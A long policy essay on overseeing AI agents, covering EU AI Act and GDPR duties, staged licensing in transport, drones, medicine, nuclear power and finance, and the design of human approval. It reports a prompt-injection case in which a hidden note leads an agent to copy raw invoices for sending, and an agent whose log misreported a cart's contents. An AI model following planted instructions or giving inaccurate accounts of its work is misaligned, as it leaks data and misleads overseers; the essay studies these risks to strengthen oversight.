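Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve an action before it takes effect. An agent at L5 could comply if its observer could follow its work, reverse its decisions and stop it safely. An emergency off-switch alone, which is all the observer has in Feng and colleagues' original definition of L5, would probably not be enough. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

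The Act calls an organisation that uses a system its "deployer". According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. The deployer must also report risks and incidents, and tell people when it uses the system to help make decisions about them.

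Gardhouse and colleagues consider these duties minimal. They read the Act as requiring providers to specify oversight measures without clearly obliging deployers to carry them out. That seems a little too pessimistic. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, which the Act requires to describe the oversight measures, so a regulator could treat a lender that ignored those measures as in breach. But Gardhouse and colleagues are right that the duty is indirect, which is odd because the deployer's staff are closest to the agent's work.

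Providers normally check their own high-risk systems against the Act and can sell them without a regulator's approval. They need an outside assessment only in limited circumstances. Regulators that license autonomous vehicles or medical devices often demand much more before they allow the next stage of use.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them because the technical standards that providers need were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system already applies to agents.

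Older systems are exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly, but those that public authorities use must comply by August 2030. An organisation that rushes an agent into service to gain this exemption might lose it when it replaces the agent's model.

### When a human signature does not count

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Panai, Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) notes that providers have duties under the GDPR and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act as well as the AI Act. For decisions about individuals, the most important of these duties is in Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018.

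Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed widening the contract exception to cover decisions that a human could also have made, so the wording of that exception may have changed.

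Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, but a 2023 Court of Justice ruling about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made it harder for organisations to avoid the article by having someone sign each decision. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, it gave only a general outline of its method and treated the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, since the lender had.

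The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court was also concerned that protection would have a gap if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

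The ruling concerned a score that passed from one company to another, so it does not directly settle cases where an agent makes a recommendation to an officer of the same lender. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities does cover those cases, and under it an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 with token human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant information. If an officer sees only the recommendation "refuse" and an approve button, or has thirty seconds for each case, the decision probably counts legally as the agent's alone.

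A lender that relies on human approval should therefore keep evidence that the approval is real, such as records of which documents officers opened and when they changed the outcome. A low rate of changes doesn't prove that officers are approving without review, because the agent's recommendations may be good. Showing that officers catch errors requires separate evidence.

Under the GDPR, human review can take a decision outside Article 22 only if someone with a real say approves the decision before it takes effect. If a lender's agent sends refusals immediately and an officer checks a sample the following week, the lender still needs one of the three exceptions, however thorough the officer is, because nobody took part in each decision before it affected the borrower. Under the AI Act, a high-risk use remains high-risk whether review happens before or after the decision.

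### Singapore's approach: fewer approvals as reliability grows

Singapore's framework for agents deals with individual actions more directly than either European law. It recommends human approval when a decision has high stakes, an action is irreversible, the agent behaves unusually, or an action crosses a boundary that the user has set. A hardship agent could then change a repayment date on its own but would need approval to refuse relief. It would also have to stop if it suddenly began to offer deferrals ten times longer than usual. The framework also recommends that organisations keep checking after launch that an agent still works as expected.

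Researchers, AI companies and government bodies from 13 countries set out ten principles for managing agents after a meeting that Singapore hosted in May 2026. In the principle on human oversight, they accepted that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and called for human decisions at defined points according to the action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility. Under this principle, the organisation can relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. Developers should use performance data to decide when to do so, instead of fixing the level of autonomy permanently.

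This gives international support to the graduated autonomy that *The Digital Apprentice* proposes. But the group also acknowledged that governance frameworks and regulation have yet to catch up with agents that earn autonomy through performance. The organisation that wants fewer approvals will usually collect the performance data itself, so it makes sense for someone else to check the data before any requirement is relaxed. Reliability is also not the only consideration, because an agent with a long record of correct refusals is less likely to make an error but could still make one that is hard to undo.

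For a European lender following this approach, a good record might justify lighter oversight measures under Article 14, since these need only be proportionate. But it would not take lending off the high-risk list or make an automated refusal a human decision under the GDPR.

### Standards bodies, financial supervisors and cybersecurity agencies

The United States has no federal law equivalent to the AI Act. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary general framework for managing AI risk. NIST's work on agents has concentrated on security. In 2025 its AI centre published work on testing how easily attackers can hijack an agent, and in early 2026 it asked companies and researchers how to secure agents more generally.

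In their replies, several companies argued against asking people to approve every action. Microsoft wanted only uncertain or higher-impact actions to go to a human reviewer. Anthropic and Perplexity warned of approval fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them. These companies sell agents and would benefit from fewer interruptions, but Singapore's group of experts identified the same problem.

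Financial supervisors have tended to extend their existing risk management rules to AI. The Monetary Authority of Singapore went further than most in guidelines it proposed in November 2025, which also cover agents. Financial institutions would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it. Reliance depends partly on how much the AI does without people, so a lender that moved its agent from L4 to L5 could need stronger controls for the same task. The AI Act's high-risk list does not distinguish between levels of autonomy.

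Cybersecurity agencies are more concerned with attacks on the agent or its overseers. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency and China's cybersecurity standards committee both warn that the human in the loop can be a weak point, because an attacker might flood reviewers with requests or exploit their limited attention. The Chinese committee also calls for "circuit breakers" and one-click control over highly autonomous operations. For OpenClaw, a popular agent, Singapore advises running the off-switch on a separate system that the agent cannot alter. An organisation that relies on human approval should therefore also limit how many requests an agent can make, and plan for what happens if the approver is overwhelmed.

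### Whether these duties suit AI agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act's oversight duties are poorly suited to agents. People cannot follow agents that act at superhuman speed, especially when several agents interact or create other agents. An automatic off-switch works only if its designers can specify in advance what should trigger it, which is difficult for an agent that faces new situations. Rolling back an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, and some actions cannot be undone. Even where oversight works, they add, it can be expensive and can remove the main benefit of an agent, its ability to work alone.

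Their criticism is strongest against the idea of a person watching every step. Article 14 does not require this, and an organisation can slow an agent down at the points that matter. A lender could let its agent assess cases at full speed but hold each refusal letter for a day. Separate software could stop all refusals if their number suddenly rose, and an officer could examine the held letters before any went out. The delay would use little of Australia's 21-day limit. It would defeat the purpose of an agent that trades shares or blocks cyberattacks.

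Irreversible actions are, if anything, a reason to keep the duties. If nobody can safely stop an agent or correct what it does, the provider cannot meet Article 14 and should not offer that agent for a high-risk use. To comply, the provider might add a delay, narrow what the agent can change or keep a person in charge of the final step. A duty that is hard to meet can therefore work as a gate, keeping an agent out of high-risk use until the provider fixes the problem, although the Act doesn't use that term.

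Gardhouse and colleagues mention only briefly that oversight reduces autonomy, and they do not estimate by how much. The loss could well be large, because an officer who has to reconsider every case from the beginning saves little time. But the high-risk duties cover a limited set of uses in which an error can deprive someone of a job, a loan or a public benefit. A lender saves money by leaving an agent unsupervised, while the borrower bears much of the harm from its mistakes and usually had no part in choosing it. This justifies some loss of efficiency, but not oversight that catches no errors or delays urgent help.

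Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment that also supports keeping people involved. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude found suppliers and managed the stock, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to staff who asked for them. Anthropic later tried again with better models and a second AI agent as "CEO", and the shop did much better in the company's own offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Even with another AI agent supervising, good results in one office did not show that the system would work well in another.

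Their most convincing criticism is that model developers do not have to disclose enough to the companies that build agents on their models. A company that builds an agent must explain the agent's limits to the people who oversee it, but it often buys the underlying model from another company and lacks the information to explain those limits well. This is a good argument for stronger disclosure rules, but not for weakening the oversight duty.

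*A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, by Hacker and Holweg, argues that in systems with several agents, oversight should also shift towards the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates them, because interactions between agents create new risks. If a lender used one supplier's agent to check income and another's to decide on relief, an officer who could stop only the second could not prevent the first from passing false figures to other systems. Someone would need the authority and the technical means to stop both.

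## How transport, medicine, nuclear power and finance license autonomous systems in stages

Companies in some older fields of autonomous technology need a regulator's permission before they start, and sometimes before each new stage, unlike most providers under the EU's AI Act. California licenses driverless cars in three stages, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied on a clinical trial when it allowed software to screen patients for eye disease without a doctor. The schemes for cars, drones, diagnostic software, nuclear plants and trading algorithms differ mainly in how much a company may decide for itself.

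### Driverless cars: three permits in a fixed order

A company that wants to run driverless cars on California's roads needs three permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The first allows testing with a driver at the wheel, the second allows testing with nobody in the driver's seat, and the third allows deployment, which means use outside a test programme. In each testing stage, a company must cover 50,000 miles for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

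Fifty thousand miles is about what four American drivers cover in a year. That distance should be enough to expose common faults, but it is far too short to show that fatal crashes are rare, so the rules also require a "safety case". California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death. The safety case must cover the software, cybersecurity, maintenance, the remote staff who help a stuck car, and the company's response to incidents. For deployment, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires a year's record of collisions and braking events. If the cars can drive without a person ready to take over, the company must also report each time a car became immobilised.

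The DMV decides whether all this is enough and may consult outside experts. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the DMV has wide discretion because the rules never define "unreasonable risk". It contrasts California's approach with that of the federal road safety regulator, which has for years invited companies to publish voluntary safety assessments. No permit depends on those assessments, and companies have tended to submit general descriptions of their products.

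A permit is valid only within the car's "operational design domain", the conditions for which the company designed the system, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. The company must certify that its cars are designed so that they cannot drive themselves outside those conditions. It must also explain what a car does when it reaches the edge of its domain, such as pulling over or handing control to a remote driver.

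According to Covington, a company needs an amended permit for seven kinds of change, from the level of automation to the days of operation. For each amendment, the company must update its safety case and test for another 25,000 miles, or 250,000 for trucks, which is half the mileage of a single original testing stage. The DMV can also narrow a permit by limiting a fleet's size, location or speed, or the weather in which it drives. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, but they continued to run on city streets.

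### Drones: the flight determines the evidence

European drone regulators base the evidence they require on the planned flight, so the same drone may need very little evidence to fly over an empty field and a great deal to fly over a city. For flights of intermediate risk, they use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which was developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. JARUS's *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024) aims to make drones no more dangerous to bystanders than crewed aircraft are, with a target of less than one death on the ground per million flight hours. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, adapts the method for the EU in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

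Suppose the water utility from the earlier example wants to inspect a pipeline by drone. The drone is one metre across and flies at up to 25 metres per second. The main steps would be as follows:

1. **Ground risk.** The route crosses small farms and scattered houses, with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre. For a drone of this size and speed, that gives a ground risk class of 3 on a scale from 1 to 10.
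2. **Reduction for safeguards.** Most people along the route will be indoors, and the drone is too light to break through a roof. The utility can subtract one point, which leaves a final class of 2.
3. **Air risk.** Part of the route is close to a small airfield, so the drone has a medium chance of meeting other aircraft. This puts it in class c on a scale from a to d.
4. **Assurance level.** The utility looks up the two classes together in a table. In the version on CAA Norway's *Select intrinsic Ground Risk Class*, a page from Norway's aviation authority, ground class 2 and air class c give level IV on a scale from I to VI.

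The level determines how much the utility must prove, and to whom. At level IV, EASA must verify the drone's design. The utility must also satisfy the national aviation authority on 17 safety objectives, including maintenance, human error and bad weather. If the authority closed the airspace to other aircraft during the inspection, the air risk would fall to class a and the assurance level to I. The authority could then accept the drone designer's own statement that the design complies. At levels V and VI, the drone would need a type certificate, the design approval used for ordinary aircraft.

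The utility must also consider what happens if the drone leaves its planned area. SORA sets separate requirements for keeping the drone inside that area, which depend partly on how many people live nearby and whether there are crowds within a kilometre. A reviewer of an AI agent could similarly ask what would happen if the agent reached systems next to the ones it is supposed to use.

SORA also rates each safeguard on how well it reduces the risk and on how good the evidence for it is, then uses the lower rating. If the utility fitted an excellent parachute but offered only its own word that it worked, the parachute would count as a weak safeguard. An organisation could apply this rule directly to an agent's off-switch or escalation procedure.

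### Medicine: a trial of one narrow question

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. If it finds more than mild disease, it refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise, it recommends another test in twelve months.

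Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) described the trial behind this decision in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. At ten primary care sites, they enrolled 900 people who had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Ordinary clinic staff took the photographs for the device after brief training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images, which expert readers graded without seeing the device's results.

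Among the 819 patients with complete results, the device detected 173 of the 198 cases of more than mild disease and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 patients. It missed about 13% of the cases and wrongly referred about 10% of the other patients. Both results met targets the investigators had set in advance. The miss rate is easier to accept in a device that works alone because a missed patient should be tested again a year later, and many people with diabetes have no regular eye examination at all.

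The authorisation covers only adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and it specifies the camera. The FDA has since cleared competing products, including EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. The agency also lets manufacturers obtain approval for certain software changes in advance, if they specify what will change and which tests the new version must pass. A manufacturer can then update its device within those bounds without a new application.

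Europe has gone further with chest X-rays. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained the EU's CE mark for ChestLink, which writes the final report on an X-ray when it classifies the image as normal with high confidence, and leaves all others to a radiologist. A "notified body", a private organisation authorised by a government, must assess medical devices in this risk class. At each hospital, Oxipit first runs the software on old images, then has people check its live reports before letting it report alone.

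*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested ChestLink on the X-rays of 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. Specialist radiologists reviewed the images to establish the correct answers. The software wrongly passed 10 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays as normal, including one of 617 with critical findings. The hospitals' original reports had missed 39 of 597 critical cases. But the software cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, about 8% of all the X-rays, so it would have saved these hospitals little work. The study was retrospective, so no patient's treatment depended on the software's report.

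A CE mark allows a company to sell a device, but a hospital may still not be allowed to use it without a medical practitioner. EU radiation protection law requires a practitioner to take clinical responsibility for each X-ray, including evaluating the result, and national rules determine how much of that evaluation software can take over. Buyers of AI agents face a similar problem, because a product's certificate does not settle whether they can legally use it without a person involved.

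### Nuclear power: levels of autonomy with no matching reviews

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has come closest to a scale of autonomy like the ones proposed for AI agents. NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027 sets out five "notional" levels:

- **Level 0:** The plant uses no AI.
- **Level 1, insight:** AI helps with tasks such as optimisation or paperwork that do not affect safety, security or control of the plant.
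- **Level 2, collaboration:** AI makes recommendations that could affect safety, and a person vets them and carries them out.
- **Level 3, operation:** AI makes decisions and runs equipment under human supervision.
- **Level 4, fully autonomous:** AI runs and adapts the system without relying on a person.

The plan says that higher levels may require more scrutiny, but leaves the review requirements for each level to later work. For now, under the existing rules, an operator can generally change a plant without the NRC's prior approval unless the change would more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident, or meets one of several similar tests. A Level 1 use would probably not need approval, while a Level 3 or 4 system in charge of safety equipment almost certainly would. Level 2 is harder to predict, because the effect of a recommendation depends on whether the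 operator really checks it.

The NRC also distinguishes autonomy from automation, which explains why plants already allow some machines to act alone. A reactor's protection system is automated because it starts when a measurement passes a fixed limit, following a rule that engineers wrote. The simple chlorine controller described earlier is also automated. An autonomous system instead learns from data when to act and what to do.

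In late 2026 the NRC still considered its existing framework largely adequate. Its staff and contractors had examined its regulations and more than 500 guides, and found that only some areas needed clarification. In *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025), an NRC data scientist lists eight types of gap, including rules that assume a person will act and start-up tests that may leave out AI. The NRC's working group preferred new guidance to new regulations, and acknowledged that without guidance neither applicants nor reviewers can easily tell whether an application is complete. According to the NRC's *Super Intelligence*, the agency has been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" since an executive order of September 2026, so searches for these documents may need both terms.

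The levels are therefore useful for describing a system, but they don't yet specify what an operator must prove. California's permits and SORA do, because each step requires its own evidence.

### Finance: limits that sit outside the algorithm

Trading algorithms buy and sell too quickly for anyone to approve each order. Since 2018, EU rules have instead required trading firms to set hard limits on their algorithms. Before an order reaches the exchange, separate controls check its price, value and volume, and block it if it exceeds a limit. Other controls restrict how many messages the firm can send and how often an algorithm can repeat the same strategy. The firm must also have a "kill" function that can immediately cancel all its outstanding orders.

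A firm introduces a new trading algorithm in stages. It first tests the algorithm away from the live market and checks with the exchange that it interacts properly with the exchange's systems. Someone chosen by senior management must then authorise its use. At launch, the firm limits the number of financial products the algorithm can trade, the number and value of its orders, and the number of markets it can enter. Staff monitor trading in real time, with automatic alerts that must arrive within five seconds of the event. The firm must tell its regulator that it trades by algorithm, but the regulator does not approve each algorithm in advance.

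Knight Capital's trading failure on 1 August 2012 shows why such limits matter. The American firm installed new software on all but one of its servers, and old code on the remaining server became active again. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, its system sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. US rules already required pre-trade controls, and the Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight's were inadequate. The regulator had not inspected the controls before they were needed, so their quality depended on the firm's own work.

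| Scheme | What the permission covers | Stages | Evidence | Who decides | Operating limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, California | A company's vehicles in a stated domain | Testing with a driver, testing without one, deployment | Test miles, incident records and a safety case | DMV | Roads, speed, weather and hours |
| Drones, EU | A planned operation | No fixed sequence, but six assurance levels | From the designer's statement to a type certificate | National authority, with EASA for riskier designs | Flight area, surrounding buffer and airspace |
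| Diagnostic software, US and EU | One device for one medical use | Clinical study, then authorisation; sometimes supervised use first | Error rates measured against expert readers | FDA or a notified body | Type of patient, image and finding |
| Nuclear power, US | A plant's licence and changes to it | Five notional levels, with no review tied to each | Safety analysis under existing rules | The operator for minor changes, otherwise the NRC | Conditions of the licence |
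| Trading algorithms, EU | A firm and the algorithms it runs | Testing, restricted launch, full use | Test results and yearly self-assessment | Mostly the firm | Price, size and number of orders |

### What an AI agent lacks

These schemes work partly because the systems they cover have narrow tasks, stable software and failures that people can count. An agent built on a language model often has none of those properties, although the organisation using it can restore some of them.

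The narrow task is the easiest to restore. A lender can restrict its hardship agent to one-month deferrals and enforce this through the tools it gives the agent. The agent's inputs are much harder to limit. A car company can list the roads its cars will drive on, but the lender cannot list everything a borrower might write in an email. An operating limit for an agent should therefore mainly restrict its actions rather than its inputs.

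Keeping an agent's behavior stable is a more serious problem. Software in cars changes too, and California requires companies to update it when necessary for safety or to comply with a change in traffic law. But the company with the permit controls those updates and can test them first. A lender usually rents its agent's model from another company, which may alter or retire it. The lender can insist on a fixed version for a time, but it may eventually have to move to a model that behaves differently. The FDA's approach of approving changes in advance is of limited help, because the lender cannot describe changes that another company has yet to make. Even the same model can give different answers to the same case on different days.

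An agent's failures are often hard to count. EASA explains that SORA concentrates on deaths partly because they are clearly defined and almost always reported. The method leaves out privacy and financial loss, which are the harms an office agent is most likely to cause. A borrower whom the agent wrongly refuses may accept the decision, and the lender would then never learn of the error unless someone rechecked a sample of refusals. Some agents' failures can be counted, such as those of ExxonMobil's data-repair system, because people can compare its repairs with a reliable reference.

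The trading controls transfer best because they don't depend on how the algorithm works. The automatic stop on refusals suggested earlier, for example, would work whatever model the lender's agent ran on. However, harm in trading grows with the size and number of orders, while a single wrongful refusal could make someone lose their home, so the lender would also need a check on individual decisions.

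The diagnostic trials also transfer fairly well if the agent does one job with a right answer that experts can establish. Mileage is the weakest model, because a vehicle meets a great variety of ordinary traffic in fifty thousand miles under its intended conditions, but fifty thousand routine address changes would provide almost no evidence of how an agent handles a refusal.

Under SORA, aviation authorities assess a drone for a specific operation rather than for safety in general. A regulator could similarly permit one agent to do one task in one organisation. Every new task would then need its own assessment, which would remove much of the appeal of a general-purpose agent. To limit this burden, the regulator could scale the evidence it requires to the risk, as SORA does, accepting a simple declaration for harmless tasks and requiring outside verification for dangerous ones.

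### Certificates of autonomy

Feng and colleagues, whose five levels of autonomy appeared earlier, propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates". A developer would submit an "autonomy case", modelled on a safety case, with evidence of how its agent behaves. The body would evaluate the agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate. The certificate would apply to only one combination of model, instructions, tools and operating environment. The developer would need a new assessment after any change that could alter the agent's behaviour. A company could check the certificate before buying the agent or connecting it to other agents.

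Like SORA, the proposal ties the permission to the setting, but frequent changes to agents could make it impractical. Developers often revise an agent's instructions several times a week. If each revision required a new assessment, most certificates would be out of date. Exempting minor revisions would require someone to decide which ones are minor, which is hard with language models because a small change of wording can have a large effect.

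The certificate could also be based on the wrong measure. Feng and colleagues' test measures how much human help an agent needs to reach a given accuracy, which is a poor guide to the harm its remaining errors would do. An agent that was right 98% of the time might earn the same certificate for cancelling newsletters as for cancelling insurance policies. The certifier would also have to consider how severe the errors would be and whether they could be reversed, as ExxonMobil's reviewers do.

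It is also hard to keep a certifier independent when the developer chooses and pays it. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone for years while it held a certificate from a German notified body, in part because it hid the material from inspectors who announced their visits. Outside certification still helps, since a company that certified itself would have been even freer to cheat. But a certifier of agents would need the right to test them in live service without warning, and a public authority would need to check the certifier.

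### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act as a model

Certificates determine whether an agent may act alone, but not who is liable if it then causes damage. In *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, Soder and colleagues (2025) look to the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 for a model. They argue that liability for AI agents should take account of autonomy, so that users bear less responsibility as they lose control.

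Under the Act, the government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The safety standard must be at least that of a careful and competent human driver. A named company, the "authorised self-driving entity", takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The person in the driver's seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how it drives while the system is on, but must take over if the system asks and gives enough warning. If nobody in the vehicle is responsible for taking over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

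This has a clear advantage over blaming a bad decision on a hardship officer who approves hundreds of an agent's decisions a day. The company that designed the system can do much more to prevent its errors. It also has to accept responsibility before anyone uses the vehicle, so an injured person doesn't have to work out afterwards which company to pursue.

The Act's sharp distinction between driving and being driven is hard to reproduce for agents, because at the consultant and approver levels the person and the agent share the work and either may have caused a mistake. A rule that moved liability to the developer only at the highest level would also give developers a reason to add an approval button that nobody used properly. The person who clicked it would keep the liability, and the agent would work much as before. To prevent this, the law would have to consider whether the approver had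 the time and information to make a real decision, as EU data protection law already does.

The Act can also rely on a shared idea of good driving, which traffic law and driving tests have established over decades. No equivalent exists for an agent that might both negotiate contracts and arrange medical appointments. Professional standards could fill part of the gap. A lending agent, for example, could be held to the standard of a competent hardship officer. This would mean applying the Act's method to one profession at a time.

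Naming a single responsible company is also harder for an agent than for a car. A car maker integrates its suppliers' parts and tests the finished vehicle. With an agent, one company may train the model, another may build the product, and the lender may connect it to its records and write the instructions. Of these companies, the lender knows the most about the borrowers and the least about the model. A law could still make the lender liable to the borrower and let it recover the cost from its suppliers. British motor insurers similarly must first pay the victims of a self-driving car and can then pursue whoever was at fault. Such a law would protect the borrower, but the lender would recover its money only if it could use its contracts and the agent's logs to show which company's part had failed.

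## How to design approval and review so that people catch errors

Regulators and companies often permit an agent to act only if a person approves its actions or checks them afterwards. How well that person catches errors depends on choices the organisation must make before the agent starts work: which actions need approval, which need only a later check, who does the checking, what that person sees, how long an approval lasts and what happens if nobody answers.

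### Which actions need approval, and which a later check

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an approval gate. Software first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then allows any action on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. Actions go on the lists according to how reversible they are and how much damage an error would do. The Australian lender might forbid its agent to change a borrower's bank details, let it grant one-month deferrals without approval, and send refusals to an officer. Actions that nobody anticipated would also go to the officer, which is the right default for an agent that chooses how to carry out its task.

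Retrospective review of deferrals is useful only if it happens soon enough to limit the effect of mistakes. If the officer sampled one-month deferrals only once a month, most of the mistakes found would already have had their effect. The officer also needs to see more than the finished letter, which may look fine even if the agent misread a payslip. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone.

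Actions that need prior approval may be fairly rare. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Miles McCain and colleagues used an AI model to classify almost a million actions by agents built on the company's models. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Nearly half of the actions were software work, though, and the proportion of irreversible actions could be much higher at a lender.

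Sorting actions one at a time can also miss forbidden requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable. The request is forbidden only because of what the agent did several steps earlier, so the software has to track where the file's contents came from.

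### Checkpoints, escalation and staged changes

Safin and Balta offer three tactics for arranging these checks, and each fails in its own way.

| Tactic | When a person becomes involved | Where it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Always, at a fixed step | The need for review is known in advance, as with refusals | The person approves without reading, or the error is not visible at that step |
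| Escalation | When the agent judges that it should not go on | Most cases are easy and the agent can recognise the hard ones | The agent is confidently wrong, or escalates so often that staff stop paying attention |
| Write staging | When someone turns a draft into an official record | The record system can hold drafts | Drafts become official automatically, or colleagues act on them too early |

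At a checkpoint, the person can approve the work, reject it or correct it. The stop always comes at the same step, so an inspector can easily confirm that it happened. Write staging works with either of the other tactics. If the lender's record system cannot hold drafts, the lender can build a separate holding area, though this adds some delay.

In one of Safin and Balta's examples, a public body uses an agent to send incoming documents to the right department. The body first had a checkpoint before each email, but replaced it with escalation as the classifier became more accurate. An expert now sees only the documents that the classifier labels with low confidence. The lender could not safely do the same with refusals, because borrowers are less likely than departments to notice a mistake.

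Their other example shows that a checkpoint can be in the wrong place. An agent turns the conditions of public funding programmes into software rules without a human approving each one. Applicants can then check and correct the profile that the system has drawn up of their project, but one bad rule could hide a programme from everyone who qualifies for it. A checkpoint on new rules would probably prevent more harm.

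Escalation saves work only if the system is good at identifying its own doubtful cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. There is some evidence that agents can recognise difficulty. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic acknowledges that it may not stop at the right moments.

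### How much a reviewer can check

If the hardship desk receives 400 requests for approval a day, reviewing them at six minutes each takes 40 hours, which requires about seven people with six productive hours each. One person could review them all in three hours and 20 minutes at 30 seconds each.

In 30 seconds, an officer can probably confirm that the name on a letter matches the file, that the letter includes the complaint details and that an amount is within a limit. Software could check all of these more reliably. The officer does not have time to compare payslips with bank statements or consider whether an illness makes a refusal unreasonable, which are the main reasons for involving an officer.

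Even four minutes can be too short. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines debt cases in Los Angeles that the creditor wins by default, usually because the debtor never responded. Court attorneys have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen legal requirements, in files that average 55 pages. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. The law students who did the audit took about 14 minutes per case. At that pace, reviewing the lender's 400 requests would take about 16 people.

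Whether a full check is worth the time depends on how often the agent is wrong and how serious its errors are. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer looked for planted errors in drafts based on company accounts. A full check took a notional 27 minutes and a missed error wasted 600, so checking every draft saved time if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of them were wrong. By the same reasoning, if a wrongful refusal takes ten hours to put right, a six-minute check of every refusal saves time once more than 1% are wrong. This counts only the lender's time, so including the harm to the borrower would justify checking at lower error rates. The AI reviewer found only 32% of the errors after looking up one line and 48% after three, but found all of them after nine.

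Who reviews a case matters, as well as how much time they have. EU data protection guidance expects reviewers to have competence and authority. It also helps if their pay and targets don't depend on how many cases they clear.

### What the reviewer sees

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one screen and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

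| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show their combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

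Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have helped too, but the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests on each of the last two screens.

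People checking an agent's work should get the facts from the systems it acts on, because the agent's own account may be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) observed people using a web-browsing agent. One participant used it to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log recorded three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

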